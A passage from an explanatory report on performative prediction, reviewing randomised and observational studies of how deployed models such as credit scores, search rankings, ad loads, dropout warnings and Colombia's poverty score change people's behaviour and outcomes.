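The second row is world A from the earlier example. The bank could never use its existing records to tell world A from world B, where the interest rate has no effect, but about 250 randomised loans would probably be enough.

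The last row is a harder case. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too small to detect with an acceptable number of interventions, it may be inappropriate to use machine learning at all, unless some other method can detect the effect. This is reasonable if the outcome is death, because a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would mean 2,000 more deaths among ten million people, and an experiment with 100,000 people in each group would probably miss it. But if the outcome is a late payment, the same rule would forbid models whose effects hardly matter.

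The test compares only averages, so opposite effects can cancel. If credit saves some firms but leads just as many others to take on debt they can't repay, the two groups will have the same insolvency rate. A significant difference is therefore evidence of performativity, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out, as Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge.

They also applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop. In part of this dataset, the site had randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome. They found a significant difference in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny (a correlation of 0.004 between position and clicks), and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000.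 These results don't show that position matters more to men, because that would require comparing the two effects directly.

Both the random assignment and the responses were real, unlike in the Google pilot. But an item's position on a page isn't a prediction about anyone. The case study shows that the test works on real records, but it measures the effect of page layout. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset collected specifically to study outcome performativity.

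### Do predictions change who applies?

The checkerboard test by Gower-Winter and colleagues, described earlier, checks whether a lender's decisions attract different applicants, which comparing outcomes doesn't reveal. It swaps predictions between blocks of feature values. In the standard version, each assignment lasts 1,000 cases. The analyst compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see which kinds of case have become more common, and repeats this over many swaps.

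The researchers added artificial feedback to a real loan dataset, and the test detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time. The test failed on a credit-card dataset where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, at every feedback strength they tried. They found no real dataset with known feedback on which to test it.

They also tried two standard alarms that monitor a model without altering its predictions. One detects rising error, and it missed the feedback in every simulation because the feedback didn't make the model less accurate. The other monitors the features. It outperformed the checkerboard test when the deployed model itself caused strong enough feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from external drift, so a deployer has to alter some predictions to learn what caused a change.

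### Rearranging search results

A search engine ranks results by predicting which ones a user will want, and the ranking affects what the user clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect on Google and Bing without access to either company's algorithm. They wrote a Chrome extension that hides each page of results as it loads, rearranges the results at random and then shows them. This takes about 40 milliseconds, which is too quick for people to notice. Someone who repeats a search sees the same arrangement. The extension records the position of each click but not the query or the website.

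The researchers recruited 85 people they trusted, in person or by email, and told them the purpose of the study. From September 2023 to January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected their behaviour, and from all pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, of which 98.9% were on Google.

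On Google, the extension either left the page unchanged or made one of six changes. Three changes each swapped a different pair of the top three general results. The others hid the shopping boxes, hid both the boxes and the ads at the top, or hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, where participants searched much less, the extension only swapped the first two results.

The top Google result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% when it moved down one place, and to about 16% when it moved down two. The table shows these losses as a proportion of the result's original clicks, along with the effects of ads and shopping boxes.

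| Change to the Google page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Down one place | 44% |
| Down two places | About 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and ads added | 44% |
| Down one place and shopping box added | 53% |
| Down one place, shopping box and ads added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box. The researchers estimated the effect of adding a box by comparing normal pages with pages where the extension had hidden it. These searches account for 3.2% of the clicks, or about 1,500, so the estimates are less certain than those in the first two rows. On Bing the effect of a swap seemed even larger than on Google, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

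Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore describe all the rankings they tried as close to performatively stable. A search engine that learned only from clicks under one of these rankings would have little evidence for changing it, even if it put the second-best result on top. This is a real example of the echo chamber described at the start of the report. The randomised data contain the missing evidence, because Google's first choice received more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

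The participants weren't a random sample of the public, and a group of only 85 people may differ from other users no matter how many clicks are recorded. But the European Commission found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom during its antitrust case against Google, which suggests that the main result isn't limited to this group.

### Performative power

That antitrust case motivated the study. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own shopping service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The case depended partly on how much such changes can redirect users.

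Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this ability in 2022, which they called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. For clicks on the top search result, the definition is

P = max over a in A of the average over q in Q of E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|

Q is a set of searches, a₀ is the platform's current arrangement of results, and A is the set of alternatives it could choose. For a search q, z is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google ranked first and 0 otherwise.

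In the experiment, moving that result to third place reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over these participants' searches is therefore at least 0.27. It could be higher, because the definition takes the maximum over all the changes Google could make, and the researchers tried only a few mild ones. Google could, for example, move a result to the second page.

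Averaging can also hide part of the effect. Suppose a swap lowers the chance of a click by 40 points for one search and raises it by 10 for another. The definition is based on the average size of these changes, which is 25 points, but the overall share of clicks falls by only 15 points. Researchers can measure only the change in the overall share, because nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements at once.

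The bound also has to hold when Google changes the page for everyone at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this requires assuming no interference, which here means that one user's clicks don't affect another's. That is plausible over a short period, since people rarely see what others click.

An investigator who applies the measure to a rival shopping site also needs to know how much of the site's traffic comes from Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through an example in which 80% of visits do, and 70% of those visits occur when the site is among the top two results. They assume an average loss of 53% for those two positions, less than the 66% in the table. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. An investigator could replace the assumed traffic shares with measured ones. The example shows that a platform with a strong effect on its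 own users has little power over a site that gets most of its visitors elsewhere.

### How wrong the predictions have to be

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody has to publish deliberately wrong predictions, which Gower-Winter and colleagues concede may be infeasible or unethical.

The objection is strongest against coin flips, which are wrong about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl give the example of a model that decides whether patients receive curative or palliative care. Random assignment would deny curative care to some patients who could be saved, and no hospital should agree to that. Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that testing before deployment can still be the more ethical choice, since it may reveal a harmful effect before a model is used on everyone. This argument is good only if the wrong predictions do little damage during the test.

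Small amounts of noise are much easier to defend. If the earlier calculation is in log-odds, the scale Wager and colleagues used for their classifier, noise of 0.1 typically moves a score of 30% to about 28% or 32%. Many credit models are probably less accurate than that for any one person, so it would be hard to say which of two such scores was wrong. Showing a search result second instead of first is similarly mild, and the participants in that experiment had agreed to take part.

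A bank can also choose between adding a little noise to many scores and adding a lot to a few. The number of cases and the noise affect the standard error only through n × σ_ν². If feedback is linear, adding noise of 0.1 to 100,000 borrowers' scores therefore gives the same precision as adding noise of 1.0 to 1,000. But noise of 1.0 would typically turn a score of 30% into 14% or 54%, while noise of 0.1 would move it by about two points. If a two-point change costs a borrower a few dollars and a 24-point change means they are refused the loan, the bank should add the smaller noise to more scores.

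Very small noise can fail, though, if the bank groups scores into a few interest-rate bands. Most borrowers would then pay the same rate with or without the noise, and the bank would learn only about those close to the edge of a band.

### Responses that random scores miss

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not measure strategic adaptation. When a bank adds noise to its scores, every applicant still faces the same underlying rule. If the rule rewards low credit-card balances, people with high noise and people with low noise have the same reason to pay down their cards before they apply, so comparing the two groups does not show how the rule affects that behaviour. If the bank instead approves loans by coin flip, nobody has a reason to change their features.

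The methods also measure short-run effects. Wager and colleagues look for an effect on the next prediction, which suits software that reacts at once. For borrowers who adapt slowly, a monthly regression would miss most of the effect. Drawing new noise every month makes this worse, because a borrower whose score is two points too high in May and two points too low in June has little to respond to. The bank could keep each person's noise fixed for several years, but then the errors in their scores would also last for years.

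In the search experiment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging one page doesn't affect how a person behaves on later searches. They kept the changes small partly for this reason. An earlier experiment on Bing, described in the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. But a permanent change to Google's ranking would give people time to adapt. Users who often found poor results at the top might start to scroll further, which would weaken the effect of position, and website owners would redesign their pages to suit the new ranking.

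Borrowers could therefore respond strongly to a new model even if an experiment with randomised scores finds no effect. They may ignore a two-point change in a score they barely understand, but rearrange their finances when they hear that the bank no longer counts card debt. To measure that response, the bank would have to change the rule for a whole group and give people time to learn about it.

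## Field experiments in which people learn and adapt

Economists have changed the rules people face and recorded how they adapted, but only on a small scale, with phone users in Kenya and people who answer online surveys. Online platforms have run much longer experiments, mostly on advertising, in which users learned from experience without knowing what had changed.

### Paying people by a rule

In 2018, 27% of adults in Kenya had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender. These lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and many borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) imitated such a lender with an app that 1,557 people in Nairobi kept on their phones for about 16 weeks. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according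 to its prediction of a characteristic such as income. A typical offer was up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for a week of using the phone like a high earner.

The researchers first recorded how people behaved in weeks without an incentive. Then they made random offers to pay people for changing a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. For each additional US cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called in those hours by only 0.5.

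The standard credit simulation assumes that the effort of changing a feature grows with the square of the change, and the researcher invents how steeply. Björkegren and colleagues kept the square but measured the steepness, α, separately for each behaviour. If a rule pays β cents per action, the average person changes that behaviour by

β / α

The table applies this to two models that predict income. The ordinary model uses the three features that best predicted income before anyone had a reason to change them. The resistant model minimises the error after everyone has made the changes the formula predicts.

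| Behaviour | Cost of change (α) | Payment per action, ordinary model | Predicted change per week | Payment per action, resistant model | Predicted change per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625¢ | +1.1 | 0.542¢ | +0.9 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395¢ | −11.3 | −0.107¢ | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065¢ | +1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | 0 | −0.121¢ | −2.1 |

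High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary model penalises texting. But people can easily text less, so the resistant model gives texting about a quarter of the weight. It keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two models and either hid the rule or showed it to them with a calculator that showed what each change would earn. They did this for predictions of income, intelligence and overall phone activity. The next table combines all three predictions and gives the typical error in the weekly payment, which averaged about $3.

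| Condition | Ordinary model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Incentive, rule hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Incentive, rule shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the rule raised the ordinary model's error by 23%. The resistant model did 62 cents better than the ordinary model when people knew the rule, and only 5 cents worse when they had no reason to change their behavior. There were only 252 and 216 person-weeks of data from the groups that saw the rule, so if the errors are roughly normal, the 62-cent difference would typically vary by about 30 cents by chance. The result is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence for the resistant model.

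The evidence for income alone is much weaker. The gap was 21 cents, and chance would typically move it by about 40 cents. People who saw the income rule made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts on average, but both differences could be due to chance. At the ordinary model's rates, these changes would add only about 14 cents to the average payment. That can't account for a 21-cent gap in typical error, so most of the gap must come from chance or from a few people who changed a great deal. The ordinary income model also explained less than 2% of the variation in income.

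The experiment also tested whether a measured response can replace a deployment, as in the plug-in method of Lin and Zrnic. From the costs alone, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that moving from a hidden ordinary model to a published resistant one would raise the combined error by at most 4%. When they made the change, the error rose by 8%. Experts might provide a cheaper estimate of the costs. The researchers asked 177 people, from economists to survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each offer. The costs implied by their guesses were generally too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

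Björkegren and colleagues deployed several models on randomly chosen people and recorded the features that followed, which comes close to contradicting the statement by Kehrenberg and colleagues that nobody has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. However, they measured income and intelligence only once, at enrolment, so their data show strategic adaptation but not outcome performativity. Each offer lasted only a week. To imitate what people might learn over a longer period, the researchers ran focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with every participant at the start. That may have sped up adaptation, but it can't show what borrowers would do after a year.

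### A one-dollar bonus

Munro (2020), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, ran a simpler experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants rated how much they liked mathematics and could then try an algebra problem. There were two waves of 316 people each. The first received a fixed payment, and the second got a $1 bonus for a correct answer. The share who answered correctly rose from 41% in the first wave to 59% in the second, far more than chance would explain. Among people who didn't like mathematics, it rose from 29% to 48%.

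Munro imagines a planner who wants to give calculators to people who like mathematics but sees only their answers to the problem. A calculator is worth 5 if the recipient likes mathematics and −6 otherwise, because of its cost. The average value of giving one to somebody with a correct answer fell from 0.57 in the first wave to 0.50 in the second. The drop was small because the second wave happened to include more people who liked mathematics (49% against 43%). With the first wave's mix, the value would have dropped to about −0.2, and the planner would have done better to give no calculators. Munro compared two waves rather than two random halves of one wave, so differences between the waves can hide part of the effect.

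People did adapt, but Munro chose the values of 5 and −6, and nobody received a calculator. The later version of the paper, *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2025), is one of the two studies that Kehrenberg and colleagues cite under outcome performativity. But the experiment showed that the bonus changed people's answers, which are the planner's features, so it is better evidence of strategic adaptation than of outcome performativity. The data may be public, since a 2022 version of the paper links to a copy.

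Munro's theory gives deployers a reason to randomise that is unrelated to research. Suppose a shop earns $10 on a sale, or $5 if the customer uses a coupon. Half its customers always buy. The other half never buy without a coupon, and 75% of them buy with one. These reluctant customers leave the product in their online basket and wait, so the shop sends a coupon to everyone who waits. Half of the regular buyers then start waiting too, and the shop earns an average of $5.63 per customer. If it instead sends coupons to a random 75% of the people who wait, fewer regular buyers wait, and it earns $5.70. The gain is small, but the shop also gets coverage, which a fixed rule wouldn't provide.

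### How searchers learn to ignore ads

Google's search ads team measured a slower kind of adaptation. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. The distribution map covers this effect, although it isn't strategic adaptation, because searchers aren't trying to get a better prediction. It also isn't outcome performativity, because their clicks depend on the ads they have seen over months as well as the one in front of them.

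Platforms usually compare two versions with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running such a test for longer isn't enough to measure how users learn. Suppose one group sees more ads than the other and so immediately clicks 10% more. Over three months, its users learn to ignore some of the ads, and the difference falls to 8%. A change of season could also lower the immediate effect from 10% to 8%, and the test result would be the same.

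Their first solution is to show both groups the same ads after the test. The immediate effect then disappears, and any remaining difference in clicks comes from what the groups learned during the test. But the researchers get no result until the test ends, often after several months.

Their second solution adds a group of users chosen at random each day. These users see the new version that day but have seen the old version on almost every earlier day. The researchers compare them with users who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same ads that day, so the season affects them equally, and the difference between them is the effect of learning so far. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, also designed experiments to follow how members' behaviour changes over time under different ads.

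Hohnhold and colleagues used the second method to follow ten changes to Google's ranking algorithms and number of ads. Users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten changes. This is evidence for geometric decay, the model of gradual response that several theorists assume, and it is much stronger than the parking data because the assignment was random. However, the study covers only one kind of behaviour, and treatments usually lasted about three months, so the researchers could have missed a slower response.

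These experiments changed a deployed ranking system and recorded how users adapted, which is most of what the ideal experiment requires. Google had a commercial reason to wait for the results. Short tests suggested that more ads would always bring in more money, but long tests showed otherwise. Partly because of the long tests, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

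Even Google could run only a limited number of these studies. Hohnhold and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from short-term measurements, but each study took three months and produced only one data point. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

### Twenty-one months of radio ads

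*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer experiment at the internet radio service Pandora, with almost 35 million listeners in nine groups, each with a different number of ads. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Each listener stayed in the same group for 21 months, between June 2014 and April 2016 according to the trial's registration (Reiley, 2018, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*).

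Goli and colleagues wanted to measure how much advertising reduced listening in total, so they didn't need to show everyone the same ads at the end. They could see the learned part of the effect in the growing difference between groups. An experiment that stopped after a month would have found only a third of the final effect, according to the abstract of a talk at the Toulouse School of Economics (2019).

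If a third of the response appeared in the first month and the rest followed geometric decay, 91% would appear within six months and 99% within a year. A second experiment on Pandora suggests that adaptation is slower. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months, and the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. Some listeners probably respond within weeks and others over years, a pattern that makes early measurements misleading.

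The published version, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, reports that the effect on paid subscriptions, which remove the ads, settled in less than six months. So even within one population, different responses to the same change can take different amounts of time to settle. An analyst who watched only subscriptions would have ended the experiment long before listening had settled. Analysts also have to count the people who leave, because if frequent ads drive impatient listeners away, those who remain will seem more tolerant than the original group was.

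The table compares these experiments with those of Björkegren and colleagues and of Munro.

| Experiment | What varied | How long one version lasted | People | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and colleagues | Payment rule based on a prediction | One week | 1,557 | Phone use |
| Munro | Bonus for a correct answer | One survey | 632 | Answers |
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Ad ranking and number of ads | About three months | Google searchers | Clicks on ads |
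| Goli and colleagues | Number of ads | 21 months | Almost 35 million | Listening time |

None of the four experiments covers a scoring rule that people know about and face for years, which is the bank's situation. The longest didn't vary a predictive model, and in the one where people were told exactly how a model would score them, they had a week to respond.

Longer comparisons may already exist inside platforms. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests and measures their combined effect using a holdout group that receives none of the tested changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers "stumbled upon" this group and used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising. If a platform kept a random group on an old ranking model in the same way, it would have a record of how people respond to two models over many years.

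Outsiders can run smaller experiments with browser extensions, as in the study of search results. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to use an extension that hides nearly all ads for some and replaces personally targeted ads for others. Replacing the targeted ads removes the effect of Facebook's targeting predictions on what a person sees. But advertisers have no reason to respond to so few users, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Facebook stopped targeting altogether.

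### When one group's model affects the other group

That limit applies to large experiments too. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 50 vacancies, and employers fill every vacancy. An employment office uses a model to choose training courses for a random half of the job seekers. The training helps them at interviews, and 30 of them find work, compared with 20 of the others, a measured benefit of 20 percentage points. If the office then used the model for everyone, there would still be only 50 jobs, so half of the job seekers would find work, as before.

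This is interference. It can be written with Y(m, s), the average outcome for people under model m when a share s of the population is under the new model, B, and everyone else is under the old one, A. A test estimates

Y(B, s) − Y(A, s)

but the office needs to know

Y(B, 1) − Y(A, 0)

Without interference, s makes no difference and the two are equal. In the example, the first is 60% − 40%, or 20 points, and the second is 50% − 50%, or zero. A larger test in the same town would measure the 20 points more precisely, but as an estimate of the benefit of full deployment it would be just as far off.

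Advertisers cause a similar problem for Google. They bid for space in front of both groups of searchers, so they can't respond to one group's ranking alone. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users are therefore unsuited to measuring how advertisers react. Information can also spread between groups. Björkegren and colleagues argue that a lender can't test the effect of publishing its rule by showing it to a few customers, because a rule that matters to people will soon leak to the rest. In their own experiment, they measured people's responses to a hidden rule only when those people had not yet seen a published rule for the same characteristic.

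Models being tested side by side can affect each other through shared training data, even when people don't affect each other. Suppose a video site tests a recommender that fills one slot in ten with a random video. People click on random videos less often, which lowers clicks by 2%. But the random slots also reveal good videos that the site would otherwise never have tried, and if every user had these slots, the better recommendations would raise clicks by 5%. The site retrains both recommenders every night on the clicks of all its users, so the old recommender starts recommending the good videos too, and the new one stays 2% behind throughout the test. The site would reject the new recommender, although using it for everyone would have raised clicks by a net 3%.

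Both recommenders train on a mixture of the data each would produce if deployed alone, so the test doesn't measure either distribution. The site can avoid this by training each recommender only on its own group's clicks. But each then has half as much data as it would in full deployment, which may hurt one's performance more than the other's.

### Separate populations and their cost

The reliable way to prevent interference is to keep the populations apart. In an online experiment published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts randomly assigned visitors to separate music markets that all offered the same songs. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own market had downloaded each song, but not the downloads in other markets. The same song could become a hit in one market and do much worse in another, so a researcher with only one market could easily have mistaken an accident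 of that market's history for an effect of the song's quality.

This is a problem for the ideal experiment too. If the bank uses each model in only one town, it can't separate the model's effect from the town's own history, however many people borrow there. Suppose default rates vary between towns with a standard deviation of one percentage point for reasons unrelated to the model. If the bank uses each of two models in k towns, the standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is about

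√(2/k)

With one town per model, the standard error is 1.4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, the bank needs about 16 towns per model, or 192 for twelve models. It can reduce the number of towns by comparing each town's default rate with its earlier rates. If those earlier rates explain 80% of the differences between towns, four towns per model might be enough, which is still 48 in all.

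A researcher can open another artificial music market at little cost, but the number of towns is fixed, and people in neighbouring towns often talk to each other and work for the same employers. Larger regions are better separated, but there are fewer of them. A country may contain only one population for testing a model that affects a national market, such as one that sets mortgage rates at every large bank.

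### From a pilot to everyone

A smaller experiment is to try the model in a few places before deciding whether to use it everywhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what such a pilot can guarantee. In their main example, the German employment agency tests a model in some job centres, perhaps only in Bavaria. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and those at highest predicted risk get training, which helps them find work sooner. The agency wants to know how accurate a model trained on these altered data would be in the rest of the country.

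Their answer depends mainly on the response rate, the share of people in the pilot whose data change after the predictions. If m of n people change, they put the share for the whole population, with 95% confidence, below

m/n + 1.645 × √[(m/n)(1 − m/n)/n]

They illustrate the theory with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3.0%), and the formula gives an upper limit of 3.1%. Under the theory, the model's log loss, a standard measure of error for probability forecasts, is therefore at most 0.30 higher on the original population than on the altered data. Only 0.01 of this comes from the limited number of people, and 0.29 from the response.

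The guarantee is too loose to be of much use. Forecasting a 50% chance for everyone, which requires no knowledge, gives a log loss of 0.69, and the permitted increase is more than 40% of that. The increase is so large because Rodemann and colleagues assume almost nothing about how people respond. When they extend the theory to a national rollout, they have to allow for a worst case in which people in the pilot fulfil the predictions and everyone else does the opposite, although job seekers in Bavaria and Hamburg probably respond more similarly than that.

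A larger pilot wouldn't help much, because it would reduce only the 0.01 and leave the rest unchanged if the same share of people responded. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In a second exercise, they simulated a job centre that trains between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest risk. The guarantee about the model's accuracy elsewhere became weaker as more people received training.

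In the real agency's data, the 1,816 changes followed a job loss, and the records contain no predictions that could have caused them, which is why Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration. Another problem is that the formula for the response rate treats the 60,147 people as independent draws from the whole country. If they came from ten randomly chosen job centres whose response rates differed by about one percentage point, the upper limit would be roughly 3.5% instead of 3.1%. If all ten were in Bavaria, the formula wouldn't justify any limit for Germany.

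Interference can make the national response rate higher than the pilot's. When people with training take jobs that others would have got, those others stay unemployed for longer. If the pilot is small, many of them live outside the pilot area, so the agency doesn't count them.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the agency gets the strongest guarantee for the model it trained before the pilot, because each round of retraining on altered data can weaken the guarantee. A retrained model may well predict better in practice, even if the agency can prove less about it. They also conclude that the agency should still use the data from every round to estimate how many people respond. To find out whether the training creates jobs or only redistributes them, the agency would have to choose whole regional labour markets at random and follow every job seeker there, including people the model never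 scored.

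## Observational studies of deployed systems

A school system or a welfare agency may use a model for years before any researcher studies its effects. The researcher can't assign anyone to a different model, but the records may contain useful comparisons that nobody planned. For example, a cut-off may give nearly identical people different labels, officials may learn a secret formula on a known date, or a news event may change what people watch and, in response, what a recommender suggests.

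### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. Every school year, the system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features such as attendance, test scores and family income. It also labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the predictions mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Kehrenberg and colleagues use such warnings as an example of a performative effect that the institution wants, since a school that acts on a warning hopes to prevent the predicted outcome.

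In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 students in all. The last cohort was due to graduate in 2021. The system ranked the students well by risk. Nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

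The scores were also much too pessimistic. Of the White students with a score of around 35%, about 80% graduated. Warnings that helped students graduate would make the scores too low, but the best estimate of a high-risk label's effect is only about five percentage points, so most of the 45-point gap must have another cause. One possible cause is external drift. The department trained each year's model on students who had been in eighth grade at least five years earlier, so if graduation rates rose in the meantime for any reason, the scores would be too low.

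To estimate the effect of a label, Perdomo and colleagues used the regression discontinuity design described earlier, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the student high-risk if the total, u, was below 0.785. In practice, a student with a score of 75% got a high-risk label and a student with 76% got a moderate-risk one. The effect of the label at the cut-off is

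τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785]

Y(high) is 1 if the student would graduate if labeled high risk and 0 otherwise, and Y(moderate) is the same for a moderate-risk label. The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They included only students within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The table gives their main estimates and two checks with narrower and wider bands.

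| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one, and doubling the width of the band halves the estimate. The log-in records also begin only in 2018, after all four cohorts had entered high school, so some districts counted as users may not have looked at these students' scores.

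The study began with 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% of them were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, it would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off. That would have taken roughly 16 cohorts instead of four, and the system didn't last that long.

### Effects that a cut-off can't reveal

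Even a precise estimate of zero at the cut-off wouldn't mean that the system had no effect. A counsellor who ignores the labels and gives more help the lower the score will treat students with 75% and 76% almost identically, so the system could change many outcomes without causing a jump at the cut-off. A student with a score of 30% might also gain a great deal from tutoring that would make no difference to a student with 75%. And if a principal sees a long list of high-risk students and hires another teacher, students on both sides of the cut-off benefit.

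Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran a second test, based on Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' idea of predicting from predictions. They trained one model to predict graduation from students' features alone, and another to predict it from the features plus the system's scores and labels. If the warnings changed outcomes, the second model should be more accurate. The two were practically equally accurate, each with an average squared error of 0.052.

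This is weak evidence against an effect. The test works only if similar students receive different predictions, which could happen here only because the department retrained its models every year. Consecutive training sets shared four of their five cohorts, so the models may have been nearly the same. An effect would have been hard to detect even if the labels had been random. If the department had given high-risk labels to a random 11% of students, the share that actually received them, and each label had raised the chance of graduation by five percentage points, knowing the labels would have reduced the squared error in predicting graduation by only about 0.0002.

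If the labels had no effect, the reason can't be found in the records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* notes that the department gave schools no firm instructions for acting on a score and didn't systematically record what they did. Schools may have ignored the labels, or they may have offered help that didn't work. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a trial in which about half of 73 schools in the Midwest were randomly assigned to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. Comparing whole schools avoided the problem of the cut-off, but the trial ended long before most of the students could graduate.

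If the warnings had worked, retraining could have undone some of their benefit. Suppose some students have a 73% chance of graduating without help and a 78% chance with it. A model trained on cohorts from before the warnings labels them high-risk, and they get help. Years later, the department trains a new model on those students, and it predicts a 78% chance for similar students. The new model doesn't label these students high-risk, so they get no help and their chance falls back to 73%. Because the department had to wait years for each cohort to graduate, a cycle like this could take a decade to show up.

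### Colombia's poverty score

The comparison in Wisconsin is valid only if nobody can move a student across the cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues checked this by counting students at each score and found no pile-up on either side of the cut-off. In Colombia, a similar count revealed one of the clearest known cases of people adapting to a score.

In the 1990s, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Like a credit score, the formula used recorded features to estimate something harder to observe (long-term living standards), though it was not a trained model.

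Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring software, and the municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

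For each year, Camacho and Conover estimated how sharply the number of people drops as the score passes 47. Zero means that scores just below 47 are about as common as scores just above it. The last column, which isn't from their paper, starts at zero in 1997 and closes half of the remaining gap to 1.6 each year, as under geometric decay.

| Year of interview | Estimated drop at 47 | Curve that closes half the gap each year |
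|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 | |
| 1995 | 0.08 | |
| 1996 | 0.08 | |
| 1997 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1998 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1999 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 2000 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 2001 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| 2002 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 2003 | 1.55 | 1.58 |

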